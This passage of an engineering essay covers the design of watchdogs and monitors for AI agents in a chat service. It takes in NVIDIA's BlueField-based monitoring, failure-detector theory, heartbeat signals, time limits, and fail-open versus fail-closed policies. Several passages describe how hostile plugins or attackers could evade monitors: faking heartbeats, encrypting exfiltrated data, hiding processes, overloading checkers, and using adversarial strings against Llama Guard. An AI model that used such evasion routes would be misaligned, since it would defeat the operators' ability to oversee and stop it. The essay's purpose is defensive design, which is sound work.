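The closest outside figures are for throughput on older hardware. Tetrate's *Doubling Envoy Throughput on NVIDIA BlueField* reports that moving encryption to dedicated circuits raised the encrypted traffic one BlueField-3 core could handle from 6.6 to 13.6 gigabits a second. A chat stream that sends 50 messages of 200 bytes each second uses 80,000 bits a second, so 13.6 gigabits would be enough for 170,000 streams. In practice the number would be much lower, because Tetrate used 5 MB payloads and small messages need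 more work per byte. The test suggests that encryption alone doesn't have to slow a chat service down, but it did not measure how long a DPU takes to judge a request or stop an agent.

### Cost and simpler hardware

The most practical objection is that few chat services can justify a DPU in every machine. NVIDIA says running Sentry on BlueField-4 raises agent capacity by up to 20%, presumably because the security work no longer runs on the main processor. Even with the full 20% gain, the card would pay for itself only if it raised the cost of each machine by less than 20%. NVIDIA's release doesn't describe the workload behind the figure, so a builder would have to repeat the comparison with its own agents.

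A small service can get much of the benefit with ordinary equipment instead of a DPU. The gateway already runs on a separate machine, and if it can also tell the management controller on the agent's host to cut the power, it can stop a frozen or compromised host. The agent must not be able to reach the management controller's network, or a hostile plugin could attack the controller. This setup cannot inspect the agent's requests and memory, which matters more for hostile code than for hangs.

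### What packets and memory reveal

A proxy sees only the destination, size and timing of encrypted traffic unless it ends the agent's connection itself and opens a second one to the destination. According to NVIDIA's automatically generated summary, DOCA Tower does this. The agent's machine then has to accept the proxy's certificate, a digital proof of identity, in place of the destination's. Programs that accept only the original certificate will stop working. The device can also read every prompt and answer, which makes it a valuable target.

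Even if the proxy decrypts traffic, a plugin can hide the customer list by encrypting it before sending it. The proxy can refuse content it cannot read, but compressed files can look much the same as encrypted ones. Encrypting the content is less useful on the path to the model, because the model has to understand what it receives. There the proxy can read the conversation and the tool calls the model requests, which is much more than a normal network filter can read.

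A model's request to run the search plugin does not show what the plugin does. The kernel's process lists may show that the plugin started another program, but not why. An attacker who controls the kernel can also remove a process from those lists. Comparing memory with network traffic helps detect this, because packets from a process missing from the lists are a strong sign of tampering.

Hardwareluxx considers it an open question whether Sentry can reliably detect all unwanted behaviour, and notes that this also depends on how the operator configures it. If the rules let an agent read a database and post to Slack, moving the monitor to another processor does not make that combination any safer. Despite its title, Gulf News' *Nvidia builds hardware ‘kill switch’ to stop AI agents that go rogue* sensibly describes Sentry as a hardware-backed safety net "rather than a universal 'off switch'".

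### Flaws in the device and reliance on one supplier

NVIDIA writes that attackers "cannot tamper with or bypass" the policies that BlueField enforces. This is true only if the device's own software has no serious flaw and the host cannot change the device's settings. A DPU that decrypts and interprets requests needs far more code than an external watchdog chip, so it is much harder to verify. An attacker who took over the DPU could read the host's memory and control its network traffic, and would have more power than one who took over the supervisor.

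As with the supervisor, the builder can use separate components for inspecting the agent's activity and for stopping it. A small timer outside the DPU can cut the agent's network link if the DPU stops sending valid heartbeats. This would catch a DPU crash, but an attacker who controlled the DPU could still fake the heartbeats.

Another concern is that NVIDIA supplies both the processors that run the agents and models and the device that monitors them. Hardwareluxx's title, which means "NVIDIA monitors NVIDIA", refers to this. A mistake in NVIDIA's designs or a stolen key for signing its updates could affect both at once. NVIDIA also has a commercial reason to present failures of its own products as minor.

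However, a supplier who knows both parts well can give the monitor access that an outsider would struggle to get, such as reliable readings of the host's memory. Operators also write their own policies, and OpenShell and Envoy are open source, so others can inspect their code. OpenShell can run on other companies' processors, but Sentry depends on BlueField. A builder who uses Sentry should therefore run the gateway and its timers on another supplier's hardware, so that a fault in NVIDIA's products cannot also stop the service from closing the user's stream.

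## How a watchdog tells a hung loop from a slow one

A watchdog on its own machine is hard to block, but it can use only the information that reaches it. Suppose one user's search goes to a newspaper archive that takes 25 seconds to find a page, and another user's search goes to a website that will never reply. For the first 25 seconds, the gateway receives no text in either case and both connections stay open. Closing a stream after 10 seconds of silence would end the healthy search, but waiting 30 seconds would leave the other user looking at half a sentence all that time.

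An isolated watchdog can't see what a plugin is doing. This is the main drawback of isolation, and the first point on which supporters of inner and outer monitors disagree. A monitor inside the agent's process can see which website the plugin is waiting for, or that the plugin has ranked 40 of 200 passages. That improves its guess about whether the loop is hung, but it still can't be certain, because the website may reply in the next second or never. No program can decide, for every other program, whether it will finish. So every watchdog needs a time limit, wherever it runs, and will sometimes stop a healthy loop.

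### What a failure detector can promise

Chandra and Toueg, in *Unreliable Failure Detectors for Reliable Distributed Systems*, studied the problem in its hardest setting, an asynchronous system, which has no limit on message delay, clock drift or the time a program needs for a single step. A crashed process therefore looks the same as one that is only "very slow". Earlier researchers had proved that, for this reason, no fixed procedure can guarantee that a group of processes agrees on a decision if even one of them may crash.

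Chandra and Toueg got around this problem by allowing the failure detector to make mistakes. Their detector keeps a list of processes it suspects of having crashed, and may later take a process off the list. They judge a detector by its completeness, which means that it eventually suspects every crashed process, and its accuracy, which limits how often it suspects healthy ones. A useful detector needs both, since it could be complete by suspecting every process or perfectly accurate by suspecting none. Chandra and Toueg proved that a group of processes can still reach a decision with a detector that makes infinitely many mistakes, provided that most of the processes work, each crashed process is eventually suspected for good by at least one working process, and from some moment on no process suspects one particular working process.

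They also describe a detector built from timeouts:

1. Every process regularly sends the others a message that it is alive.
2. If no message from process q arrives within the time limit, the receiver adds q to its list of suspects.
3. If a message from q arrives after all, the receiver removes q from the list and raises the limit for q.

If there is a maximum time that healthy processes stay silent, raising the limit after each false alarm works even when nobody knows that maximum. For example, if the limit starts at 1 second, each false alarm adds a second, and a process's longest healthy silence is 25 seconds, the detector can raise at most 24 false alarms about that process, because the limit will then be 25 seconds.

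A watchdog cannot copy this scheme unchanged, because the limit can grow indefinitely. A hostile plugin could repeatedly stay silent until the limit expires and then send a message, raising the limit each time until it reaches an hour. Chandra and Toueg assume that processes may crash but do not act maliciously. The builder can cap the limit, but the watchdog will then keep flagging as hung any healthy process that needs longer than the cap. Unless the builder knows that all healthy work finishes within the cap, the watchdog cannot guarantee both a firm bound on stop latency and an eventual end to false alarms. It needs the firm bound, so its design has to allow some false alarms.

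The harm from a false alarm depends on what the system does to the suspected process. In Chandra and Toueg's design, the process carries on as before, so a mistake only causes delay. Isis, an older toolkit for distributed programs, forced every suspected process to crash. Chandra and Toueg point out that a system that does this has to set its timeouts close to the worst case, while theirs can stay close to the average. The Isis timeout was more than 10 seconds at the time.

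A watchdog that kills the agent at the first sign of trouble resembles Isis. The gateway can do better by holding back new text after one second without a sign of progress and closing the stream only after a longer silence. If the loop was just slow, the user notices a short pause. The gateway should release the held text only after the monitor approves it, so that a hostile plugin gains nothing by resuming its heartbeats. The supervisor can also freeze an agent before killing it, although a website may drop its connection to a frozen process.

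### Which rules a monitor can enforce

There is also a theoretical reason for the time limit. In *Enforceable Security Policies*, Schneider considers monitors that follow a program's steps and end it when its next step would break a rule. Because such a monitor cannot know what the program would do later, Schneider proved that it can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a program breaks at a definite moment, with no way to undo the breach afterward. "Send no message after reading a file" is a safety property, but "respond eventually" is not, because a program that has been silent so far may still respond. In Schneider's example of a shop, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except delivering, but it cannot make the seller deliver.

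If the loop must respond within one second, it breaks the rule at a definite moment, so the deadline is a safety property and a watchdog can detect the breach. Schneider shows that a monitor still can't enforce the deadline, because it would have to prevent the step that breaks the rule, and that step is the passing of time. A monitor can enforce a limit counted in the program's own steps, such as 20 tool calls per question, because it can end the program before it exceeds the limit. Such a limit doesn't help with the silent hang, however, since the waiting plugin has used only one call and will never make another.

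The remedy is to word the rule differently. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, by Basin, Jugé and colleagues, distinguishes actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. One sample rule requires a system to deliver something within three ticks of a request, and a monitor can detect a late delivery but not prevent it. Another forbids any login within three ticks of a failure, which a monitor can enforce by refusing the login.

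For the chat service, the builder should therefore replace "the loop responds within a second" with "the gateway forwards nothing once a second has passed without valid progress". The gateway controls forwarding, so it can enforce this rule whatever the loop does, but it can't guarantee that the user gets an answer.

The theory doesn't determine how many seconds the limit should be. Schneider notes that making a monitor stricter never violates a safety property, even if the monitor ends up permitting nothing. A gateway with a limit of zero seconds would therefore satisfy its rule but deliver no output.

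### Five signals

The time limit has to measure the silence of something, and the choice of signal determines which faults the watchdog can detect.

| Signal | A fault it catches | A fault it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain heartbeat | The loop's process crashes | The loop hangs, but a separate thread keeps sending |
| Windowed heartbeat, which must come neither too late nor too early | Runaway code sends signals as fast as it can | A clock-driven routine sends at perfect intervals while the loop hangs |
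| Check-ins from every task | The checking thread dies while the sending thread carries on | Every task runs, but on corrupt data |
| Challenge that needs a fresh, correct answer | A component repeats a stored reply | The loop passes every stage but achieves nothing |
| Evidence of progress, such as approved token numbers | The loop hangs while its heartbeats continue | The loop produces harmless, useless text without end |

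A plain heartbeat, like a lease renewal, should not come from a separate timer thread, because that thread can keep running after the evaluation loop hangs. But if the loop sends the heartbeat after each complete pass, the 25-second archive search looks like a hang.

Windowed heartbeats suit hardware better than networks. Ganssle's *Watchdogs Redux* describes a Freescale processor with a mode that accepts the signal only in the last quarter of the period. If the period is one second, the program has to send the signal 750 to 1,000 milliseconds into it, and runaway code is very unlikely to do that repeatedly. Network delays vary, though. If the loop sends a heartbeat every 250 milliseconds, and the network delays one by 200 milliseconds but not the next, the two arrive only 50 milliseconds apart. A gateway should therefore count heartbeats over a longer period, for example treating more than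 44 in ten seconds as a fault, and use an ordinary timer to detect missing ones.

Requiring every task to check in catches partial failures. In Ganssle's recommended scheme, each task raises its own counter whenever it runs. A watchdog task regularly compares the counters with each task's minimum and maximum, kicks the hardware timer only if all of them are in range, and resets the counters. A task that starts every 50 milliseconds should reach a count of about 20 in one second. For less regular tasks, Ganssle advises running the full test suite, for a day or a week if necessary, and recording the lowest and highest counts. He accepts that some tasks run too rarely for this and need a separate limit, perhaps of hours.

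An agent complicates the scheme because its normal counts depend on what it is doing. During a web search, the checking thread in the chat service has nothing to check, so a fixed minimum count would raise an alarm at every long search. Comparing the counters works better, because the sending thread should never get ahead of the checking thread. This catches the unchecked stream without raising an alarm during a search. It doesn't stop a hostile plugin in the same process, which can write any number into the counters.

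A challenge makes the signal harder to produce by accident. The watchdog sends a new random number, and each stage of the loop transforms it in turn, so a correct answer shows that every stage has run since the number was sent. Ganssle describes a simpler version, in which the program sets a variable to a starting value, adds a fixed number at each checkpoint, and resets the timer only if the total is right. Code that jumps into the middle of the sequence gets the wrong total. But the right total is always the same, so a component that has stored one correct message could send it forever.

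A challenge adds little protection against hostile code, because a plugin in the loop's process can read how the stages transform the number and calculate the answer itself. A challenge also can't distinguish a slow search from a hang, because the loop can't finish its pass while it waits for the plugin, whether the plugin is slow or hung.

Unlike the other signals, evidence of progress is something the watchdog can collect without the loop's help. The gateway numbers the tokens itself, and the supervisor can count the bytes that pass through its proxy. Ganssle describes a similar hardware method by Karthik Shankar and Roman Lysecky. It compares the addresses of the instructions a processor runs with a record made during development, and reacts if the program goes somewhere unexpected, fails to reach an expected place or repeats a loop too often. The circuit added about 3% to the silicon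 area of an ARM processor, and the watched program needed no extra code.

An agent's steps vary far more than an engine controller's because a model chooses them. A watchdog that compared them with a record of normal runs would have to allow so much variation that it would catch little. Some patterns are still suspicious in almost any agent, such as ten identical searches in a row. A maximum answer length also stops a loop that would otherwise write forever.

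The builder can combine these signals and stop the service when any one fails, since Schneider shows that monitors of the kind he studied enforce all of their rules when they run side by side. However, each signal adds its own false alarms. In the chat service, a plain heartbeat quickly reveals a crash, and token numbers reveal a hang whenever text is due.

### The heartbeat in Toyota's engine computer

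A lawsuit against Toyota produced unusually detailed evidence about a heartbeat that came from the wrong component. The plaintiffs included Jean Bookout and the estate of Barbara Schwarz, according to the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013). They blamed the crash of a 2005 Camry on unintended acceleration.

Michael Barr, the plaintiffs' expert, reports on about 18 months of work with Toyota's source code in his slides, *2005 Camry L4 Software Analysis*. The engine computer ran 24 tasks, all of them meant to be active all the time. A clock interrupt routine kicked the computer's hardware watchdog timer. The processor runs such a routine at regular intervals whatever the tasks are doing, so the kicks could continue after a task had died. Barr concluded that the watchdog could never detect the death of most tasks. It also tolerated processor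 overloads of up to 1.5 seconds.

The slides list what happened in vehicle tests when each task died. The watchdog restarted the computer in only one of the 24 cases. In 15 cases, no protective mechanism detected the failure in at least one test. In the remaining eight, other mechanisms stalled the engine or cut its power, but in four of those they did so only after the driver moved a pedal.

The most dangerous case involved a task that Barr calls Task X. It turned the position of the accelerator pedal into a command for the throttle, which controls engine power. It also contained all five of the software's fail-safe modes, so the car lost both throttle control and the fail-safes if the task stopped running. In a test with the cruise control set to 68 miles an hour, the car accelerated to more than 90 after the task stopped, and no fail-safe acted for 30 seconds. If the driver was already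 touching the brake when the task stopped, the car kept accelerating until the driver took their foot completely off the brake.

A second chip monitored the main processor, but once Task X stopped running, the chip had no information about what the driver wanted. Barr proposed that this chip restart the main processor whenever the driver was braking and the throttle wasn't closing. It already received the signals it needed, so he put the cost per car at zero. His rule compares the result with an independent measurement, as the gateway does when it counts tokens itself.

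NASA had earlier studied Toyota's electronics for the US road safety agency and reached a conclusion that sounds very different. It published the results in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011). The US Department of Transportation quoted NASA's lead engineer as saying that the team "found no evidence that a malfunction in electronics caused large unintended accelerations". IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System* reports that the Transportation Secretary went further and declared without qualification that no electronic cause existed.

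NASA's wording, unlike the Secretary's, allows for a fault that NASA didn't find. Barr argues that NASA worked with wrong information. He says Toyota told NASA that the software used 41% of its stack, the memory for temporary data, but he calculated 94%. A stack that overflows can corrupt the data that keeps tasks running. He also says NASA never received the monitor chip's code and wrongly believed that the main processor's memory had error correction.

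According to Barr's account in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), the jury awarded $1.5 million in compensation for each victim and found "reckless disregard", and Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

Barr, an expert for one side, concedes in his slides that he could not identify the specific software defect with certainty. He could say only that the death of Task X was more likely than not, partly because restarting the car erased any trace of it. The verdict therefore doesn't prove what happened in the Bookout car. The finding about the watchdog is stronger because it doesn't depend on the cause of the crash. When tasks were deliberately ended in tests, the watchdog timer usually didn't react. The tests don't show how often tasks die on the road.

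The equivalent mistake in a chat service is to have a background thread send heartbeats for an evaluation loop it never checks. A builder can find it with the same kind of test, by stopping each thread in turn and recording whether the watchdog reacts.

### Choosing the time limit

Suppose the monitor sends the gateway four heartbeats a second, each after a finished check, and the gateway closes the stream when a gap exceeds one second. An answer that takes 60 seconds contains 240 gaps. If p is the share of healthy gaps that exceed the limit and n the number of gaps, the chance of wrongly stopping a stream is

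P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ ≈ n × p

If one gap in a million is late, P is 240 × 0.000001, or about 0.024%. A service with a million such streams a day would wrongly stop about 240 of them. An agent that works for eight hours has 115,200 gaps, so the same limit would wrongly stop it about 11% of the time.

The exact formula assumes that late heartbeats are independent, which they rarely are. An overloaded server delays the heartbeats of all its streams at once. The average would be no higher than 240 wrong stops a day, but there might be several thousand on one day and few or none on many others.

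A longer limit causes fewer wrong stops but lets more text through unchecked when the monitor really hangs. The table assumes that late gaps become ten times rarer with every extra half second, text arrives at 50 tokens a second, and the network adds no delay.

| Limit | Share of healthy gaps over the limit | Wrong stops per million streams | Unchecked tokens per real hang |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 1 in a million | 240 | 50 |
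| 1.5 seconds | 1 in 10 million | 24 | 75 |
| 2 seconds | 1 in 100 million | 2.4 | 100 |
| 3 seconds | 1 in 10 billion | 0.024 | 150 |

The value of a longer limit depends on how often the monitor hangs. If it hangs in 100 of the million streams, raising the limit from one second to two lets out 5,000 more unchecked tokens a day and avoids about 238 wrong stops, or 21 tokens for each stop avoided. Raising it from two seconds to three lets out another 5,000 tokens but avoids only about two more wrong stops, or more than 2,000 tokens for each. For most services, only the first increase would be reasonable.

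Real delays may not become rarer so steadily. The longest gaps often have separate causes, such as a restarting server, so a builder has to measure them. To be 95% confident that fewer than one gap in a million exceeds the limit, the builder needs about three million healthy gaps, none of them late. At 240 gaps per stream, that takes 12,500 streams. The streams should include the busiest hours, when heartbeats arrive late.

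Holding text before closing the stream removes much of the conflict. If the gateway holds new text after one second and closes the stream after three, a real hang still exposes only 50 tokens. Under the table's assumptions, about 240 users a day notice a pause, and the service wrongly closes a stream about once every six weeks.

### Deadlines for tool calls

A limit of three seconds would still end the 25-second archive search. Raising the limit for everything to 30 seconds would be a poor solution, because a crash in the middle of a sentence would then also take 30 seconds to detect. The loop can instead declare each long call in advance:

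1. Before the call, the loop sends the supervisor the name of the tool and the time it wants.
2. The supervisor looks up the maximum that the builder has set for this tool and grants the shorter of the two times. It measures the time on its own clock.
3. The supervisor passes the deadline to the gateway, which suspends its ordinary silence limit until then. It forwards no text from the loop in the meantime.
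4. If the plugin finishes in time, the ordinary limit applies again. If it doesn't, the supervisor ends the plugin's process and the loop continues without the result.
5. If the loop doesn't resume within the ordinary limit after that, the gateway closes the stream.

The plugin needs its own process so that the supervisor can end a stuck call without ending the whole loop. Then, if a website never replies, the user loses one search result instead of the conversation. The gateway forwards nothing during the call, so a long deadline doesn't increase the amount of unchecked text. The gateway can also tell the user that a search is running, so the loop doesn't have to.

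Some calls need more time than the builder allowed. If the supervisor granted every request for an extension, a plugin with a 20-second deadline could request another 20 seconds at the nineteenth second of each period and run forever. The supervisor should therefore grant an extension only when it directly observes evidence of progress, such as data arriving through its proxy.

Extensions need a ceiling as well as evidence of progress, because a hostile website can send one byte a second indefinitely. One simple method is to halve the time granted at each extension, which always keeps the total below twice the first deadline. For example, a first deadline of 20 seconds leads to extensions of 10, 5, 2.5 seconds and so on, for a total of less than 40 seconds.

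A loop can also exceed the ceiling by starting new calls. One hundred searches of 20 seconds each would keep a user waiting for more than half an hour, even though every call met its deadline. The supervisor should therefore limit the total time for each question's tool calls, for example to 120 seconds, and refuse to start another call once that time is used up. Only the operator, or a person who can see what the agent is doing, should be able to raise this limit.

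The right deadline also depends on what the tool can do. A search that only reads pages does little harm if it runs 20 seconds too long, but a faulty plugin that deletes 100 files a second can delete 2,000 in that time. Tools that change things should have short deadlines, even though stopping them halfway causes problems of its own.

Some useful work, such as a ten-minute test of a new program, takes much longer than a chat user would wait. The loop can start this work as a background job. The tool call then returns a job number immediately, and the loop fetches the result later. The usual silence limit still applies to the conversation. The job runs in its own control group with its own deadline, and the supervisor ends it at that deadline even if the loop is no longer tracking it.

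## What should happen when the watchdog is wrong or fails

A time limit will sometimes stop a search that is working properly, and the monitor that enforces it can crash. The builder of the chat service has to plan for a monitor that stops a harmless answer, misses a harmful one or returns no verdict. People disagree most about the missing verdict, because the service must then either stop (fail closed) or continue unchecked (fail open).

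### Failing closed or failing open

Supporters of failing closed argue that a check is of little use if it stops working whenever something breaks. LangWatch takes this approach for complete answers, so its gateway sends an error instead of the answer if the checking service is unavailable. tianpan.co's *Your Guardrail Is a Model Too* describes running unchecked as especially serious for a consumer chat product whose users include children and for a healthcare product whose filter enforces a legal limit.

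Supporters of failing open point to outages a broken check can cause. tianpan.co describes a typical one, in which every request failed for forty minutes even though the model worked all night. The safety classifier had timed out, and the code around it turned each timeout into a refusal. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, had a longer outage in November 2025. A corrupted file crashed the module that tells bots from people, and the network had serious trouble delivering traffic for about two hours and ten minutes. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) concludes that the software should have let visitors through with a default classification.

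The two sides often have different checks in mind. A website that loses its bot detection for two hours gets some unwanted visitors, which is usually better than turning every visitor away. A medical chat service that loses its dosage check may injure someone. Bhavsar, in *Production Guardrails for AI*, reports that in most live systems, checks for safety and legal compliance fail closed while checks for tone and formatting fail open.

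Many teams never deliberately choose whether their watchdog fails open or fails closed. According to tianpan.co, this usually depends on how a programmer happened to handle errors. Code that logs the error and continues fails open, and code that treats any error as a refusal fails closed.

### Defaults in current products

Suppliers of AI gateways and filters have not settled on a common default. Cloudflare's Guardrails is a gateway feature that checks prompts and answers for categories of harm, and *Usage considerations* gives the rule for categories an operator has chosen to block. A preview of an updated Cloudflare page adds the rule for categories the operator only wants to flag. Google Cloud's *Integrate Model Armor with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform* describes a filter for Google's Gemini models. LiteLLM is a gateway that can call checks from several companies, including the one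 in its *Gray Swan Cygnal Guardrail*.

| Product and check | Default if the check gives no verdict |
|---|---|
| LangWatch, complete prompts and answers | Fails closed |
| LangWatch, pieces of a stream | Fails open after 50 milliseconds |
| Cloudflare, "block" categories | Fails closed |
| Cloudflare, "flag" categories | Fails open |
| Microsoft, Azure OpenAI filter | Fails open |
| Google Cloud, Model Armor | Fails open |
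| LiteLLM with Gray Swan Cygnal | Fails open |
| LiteLLM with PromptGuard | Fails closed |

An operator who uses both LiteLLM checks with their default settings therefore has one check that lets traffic through during an outage and one that stops it.

Streaming complicates Cloudflare's rule. On one interface, Guardrails checks a streamed answer and logs the result but delivers the whole answer regardless. On the other, it holds the entire answer until the check finishes, so the text no longer streams.

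LangWatch lets operators choose whether its gateway blocks complete prompts and answers or lets them through when an evaluator fails. For pieces of a stream, the gateway always fails open, meaning it lets them through, which LangWatch calls "a performance invariant, not a policy choice". The switch for complete prompts and answers is misleadingly named "Default-block on evaluator failure". According to LangWatch's documentation, turning it on makes the gateway fail open, so a cautious operator could easily set it the wrong way round.

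A service that fails open should at least report that it did. Microsoft's filter returns an ordinary success code but adds an error object with the message "The contents are not filtered". The chat service's gateway could look for that object and withhold the answer, so the system would fail closed despite Microsoft's default. Skipped checks are harder to detect with Google's filter. Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* warns that an answer without a block signal does not prove that the filter ran, and advises operators to count skipped checks separately in the logs.

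### The price of each choice

Suppose the service and its monitor are each available 99.9% of the time and fail independently. If the service fails closed, users get answers only when both work, which is 0.999 × 0.999, or about 99.8% of the time. In a 30-day month, they lose about 86 minutes of service, compared with 43 if the service didn't depend on the monitor. If the service fails open, it stays available 99.9% of the time but runs unchecked for about 43 minutes a month.

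If the service gives a million answers a day, evenly spread, about 30,000 answers a month fall within the monitor's downtime. Suppose the monitor would have correctly stopped one in 10,000 of them. Failing open then lets three harmful answers through, while failing closed blocks those three but also withholds nearly 30,000 harmless ones. Failing closed is the better choice if one harmful answer does more damage than losing about 10,000 harmless ones. That is probably true of instructions for a fatal dose but not of a recipe that contains rude language.

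The model and the checker may not fail independently. If both run in one data centre, a power cut stops them together, and failing closed loses no additional answers during that time. Overload is worse because, according to tianpan.co, teams tend to give the checker less capacity than the model, so it saturates first when traffic rises. The 43 minutes then fall in the busiest hours and affect more than 30,000 answers.

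The share of harmful answers can also change, because an attacker can exploit either policy. If the service fails open, the attacker can overload the checker and then send the requests it would have stopped. If refusals are the weak point, the attacker can trigger them. tianpan.co cites research in which strings of about 30 characters made Meta's safety model, Llama Guard 3, wrongly reject over 97% of the requests that contained them. Someone who slipped such a string into a shared prompt template could shut out most of its users. Cloudflare's Guardrails uses a version of the same model.

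Several measures reduce the need to choose:

- The gateway's short hold for late heartbeats can also cover the restart of a failed monitor.
- A simpler check can take over. tianpan.co suggests pattern rules, a small local classifier or stored verdicts for repeated prompts.
- If the monitor cannot read a new set of rules, it can keep the last valid set, as the earlier version of OpenShell did. Cloudflare calls this "fail stale" and now tries it before failing open or closed. It doesn't help when the monitor returns no verdict.

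For the chat service, approval by sequence number already fails closed, because unapproved text stays in the gateway's queue. The builder can let checks of tone and formatting fail open. Tools that change something should also fail closed, since the service may be unable to undo an unchecked deletion or payment.

### Two or three watchdogs

Extra watchdogs can reduce wrong decisions as well as outages, depending on how the builder combines them. Suppose each watchdog misses 1% of real faults and wrongly stops 0.1% of healthy answers, and that their mistakes are independent. If either of two watchdogs can stop the service, only 0.01% of faults get past both, but false stops rise to about 0.2% of healthy answers. If both must agree before the service stops, false stops fall to 0.0001%, but about 2% of faults get through.

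With three watchdogs, the builder can require two votes for a stop. A fault then gets through if at least two miss it. For a miss rate m, the probability is

3m²(1 − m) + m³

which is about 0.03% when m is 1%. The same formula gives the false stops if m is the false-stop rate.

| Rule | Missed faults | False stops | False stops per million healthy answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One watchdog | 1% | 0.1% | 1,000 |
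| Either of two may stop | 0.01% | About 0.2% | About 2,000 |
| Both must agree | 1.99% | 0.0001% | 1 |
| Two of three | About 0.03% | 0.0003% | 3 |

Two-of-three voting produces fewer misses and fewer false stops than a single watchdog, but the builder must decide how to count the vote of a watchdog that has crashed. If its silence counts as a vote to continue (failing open), the other two must both agree to stop the service, and misses rise to 1.99%. If its silence counts as a vote to stop (failing closed), either of the others can stop the service alone, and false stops rise to about 0.2%.

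A false-stop rate of 0.1% would be excellent for a content check. tianpan.co reports rates from well under 1% to over 25% on public tests, depending on the data and the category. Bhavsar warns against chaining several such checks, any of which can block an answer. If five independent checks each pass 90% of harmless answers, only about 59% (0.9⁵) get past all five.

False stops also tend to stay hidden, because users usually rephrase or leave without complaining, so tianpan.co recommends that people regularly read a sample of what the monitor blocked. Operators should also track the share of answers blocked, since a supplier can update its safety model even when the operator changes nothing.

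### When one cause disables every copy

The gains in the table depend on the watchdogs making mistakes independently. If all three run the same safety model with the same rules, they will miss the same disguised instruction, and requiring two of three to agree will be no better than using one.

Even a small overlap in what the watchdogs miss can raise the total considerably. Suppose 10% of each watchdog's misses have a cause that affects all the watchdogs at once. These shared misses amount to 0.1% of faults. They raise total misses from about 0.03% to 0.12% if two of three watchdogs must agree, and from 0.01% to 0.11% if either of two is enough. A fourth identical watchdog would hardly help, because the shared misses would remain. The builder gains more by combining a safety model, a set of pattern rules and a simple timer, and by not updating them all on the same day.

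Cloudflare's outage of 2 July 2019 shows how thoroughly a shared cause can defeat redundancy. The company had machines in more than 180 cities, so losing one site would have done limited damage. But every machine used the same rules for the web application firewall, which protects customers' sites from attacks. *Details of the Cloudflare outage on July 2, 2019* (Graham-Cumming, 2019) is unusually open for a company report and names 11 weaknesses that contributed to the outage.

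At 13:42 UTC, a Cloudflare engineer released a new firewall rule in a test mode that blocked nothing. The servers still had to run the rule, and it contained a badly written search pattern. Its critical part could divide a text in many ways, and the software tried them one after another. Matching "x=x" took 23 steps, and with 20 x's after the equals sign it took 555. On real traffic, the rule used up the processors that handled web requests, and Cloudflare lost about 80% of its traffic.

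Cloudflare normally released software in stages, starting with its own employees, but sent firewall rules everywhere at once to respond quickly to attacks. Its distribution system usually reached every machine in under three seconds. The automatic tests had checked whether the rules blocked the right requests but had not measured how much processor time they used. A safeguard against excessive processor use would have helped, but engineers had mistakenly removed it a few weeks earlier while trying to reduce the firewall's processor use.

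Cloudflare's tools for stopping the firewall partly depended on the network that had failed. At 14:02, staff proposed switching the firewall off worldwide, but they couldn't log in to the internal control panel because the login service ran on that network and was down. A security rule had also disabled some staff accounts because they rarely used the panel. Staff had to use a bypass that few of them had practised. Customers couldn't reach their own settings either, because that traffic crossed the same network.

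A team member switched the firewall off at 14:07, and traffic returned to normal by 14:09. The login problems thus explain at most five of the 27 minutes. Identifying the firewall as the cause took 18 minutes, from the release at 13:42 until 14:00. The off switch worked well once someone could reach it. Cloudflare ended the outage by deliberately failing open, running without this firewall for 45 minutes while its other protections continued.

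In both of its large outages in late 2025, Cloudflare's own security systems again kept staff from the tools they needed. By spring 2026 the company had built backup access to 18 key services and held an exercise with more than 200 employees. So for the chat service, an operator must be able to stop the agent without logging in through the gateway, the agent's machine or any service that depends on them.

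### When stopping is not the safe state

Failing closed is safe only if the system is safe when stopped. An aircraft cannot switch off its flight controls in midair, and a robot that freezes while gripping someone's hand keeps injuring them. Engineers therefore have to choose a safe state, which is the condition they put a system in when they can no longer trust it to continue.

The Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s, replaces the stop with a change of controller:

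1. A complex controller, which performs well but which nobody has fully verified, normally gives the commands.
2. A simple controller, small enough for engineers to verify, stands ready to take over.
3. A decision module measures the machine's state at regular intervals. It knows from which states the simple controller can still keep the machine safe.
4. If the complex controller could take the machine out of those states before the next measurement, the module hands control to the simple one.

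Suppose a delivery robot drives towards a wall at its top speed of 4 metres a second, and its brakes slow it by 2 metres a second every second. It needs 4 metres to stop. If the module measures ten times a second, the robot can travel another 0.4 metres before the next measurement. The module must therefore hand over to the simple controller, which only brakes, while the wall is still at least 4.4 metres away.

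*AuthGuard-R* (2026) proposes a related arrangement for robots controlled by a language model. A gate refuses ordinary actions if a signature is invalid, the data about the robot's surroundings are out of date or the policy check crashes. A separate policy approves a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked position or asking a person for help, so the robot can still take them when the gate fails closed. The proposal also requires that a gate crash never allow the robot to carry out an unchecked command from the model.

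Closing a chat stream is usually safe, but a half-finished answer can do harm. For example, "Take two tablets" is dangerous if the next words would have been "only if you have no kidney disease". The gateway can reduce this risk by releasing only whole sentences and clearly marking the answer as incomplete. Tools also need to be safe to interrupt. A plugin that moves files should copy each one before deleting the original, so that an interruption leaves an extra copy instead of losing the file.

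The hardest case is a user in distress, such as someone who has just described thoughts of suicide when the monitor fails or flags a word in the conversation. Microsoft's severity table lists a plea for advice from a person struggling with thoughts of self-harm as an example of "low" severity, and the strictest filter setting filters even that level. If a prompt triggers the filter, the service returns an error. Unless the application handles that error with care, a person who asked for help gets a technical message or nothing.

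The chat service can borrow the idea of a simple controller. The gateway should store a short message that people have written and reviewed, with contact details for emergency and crisis services in the user's country. It can send this message without calling the model, the loop or the monitor. Since a failed monitor can't detect which users are in distress, the message should appear at every unexpected stop in a service where conversations with distressed users are likely. Most users will find it irrelevant, but that does little harm. If the service has human staff, the gateway can also offer to connect the user to one of them.

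However, the proof behind Simplex does not apply to conversations, because nobody can calculate how far a conversation is from harming someone the way engineers can calculate a braking distance. A fixed message also cannot respond to what the person writes next.

### A legal duty to allow interruption

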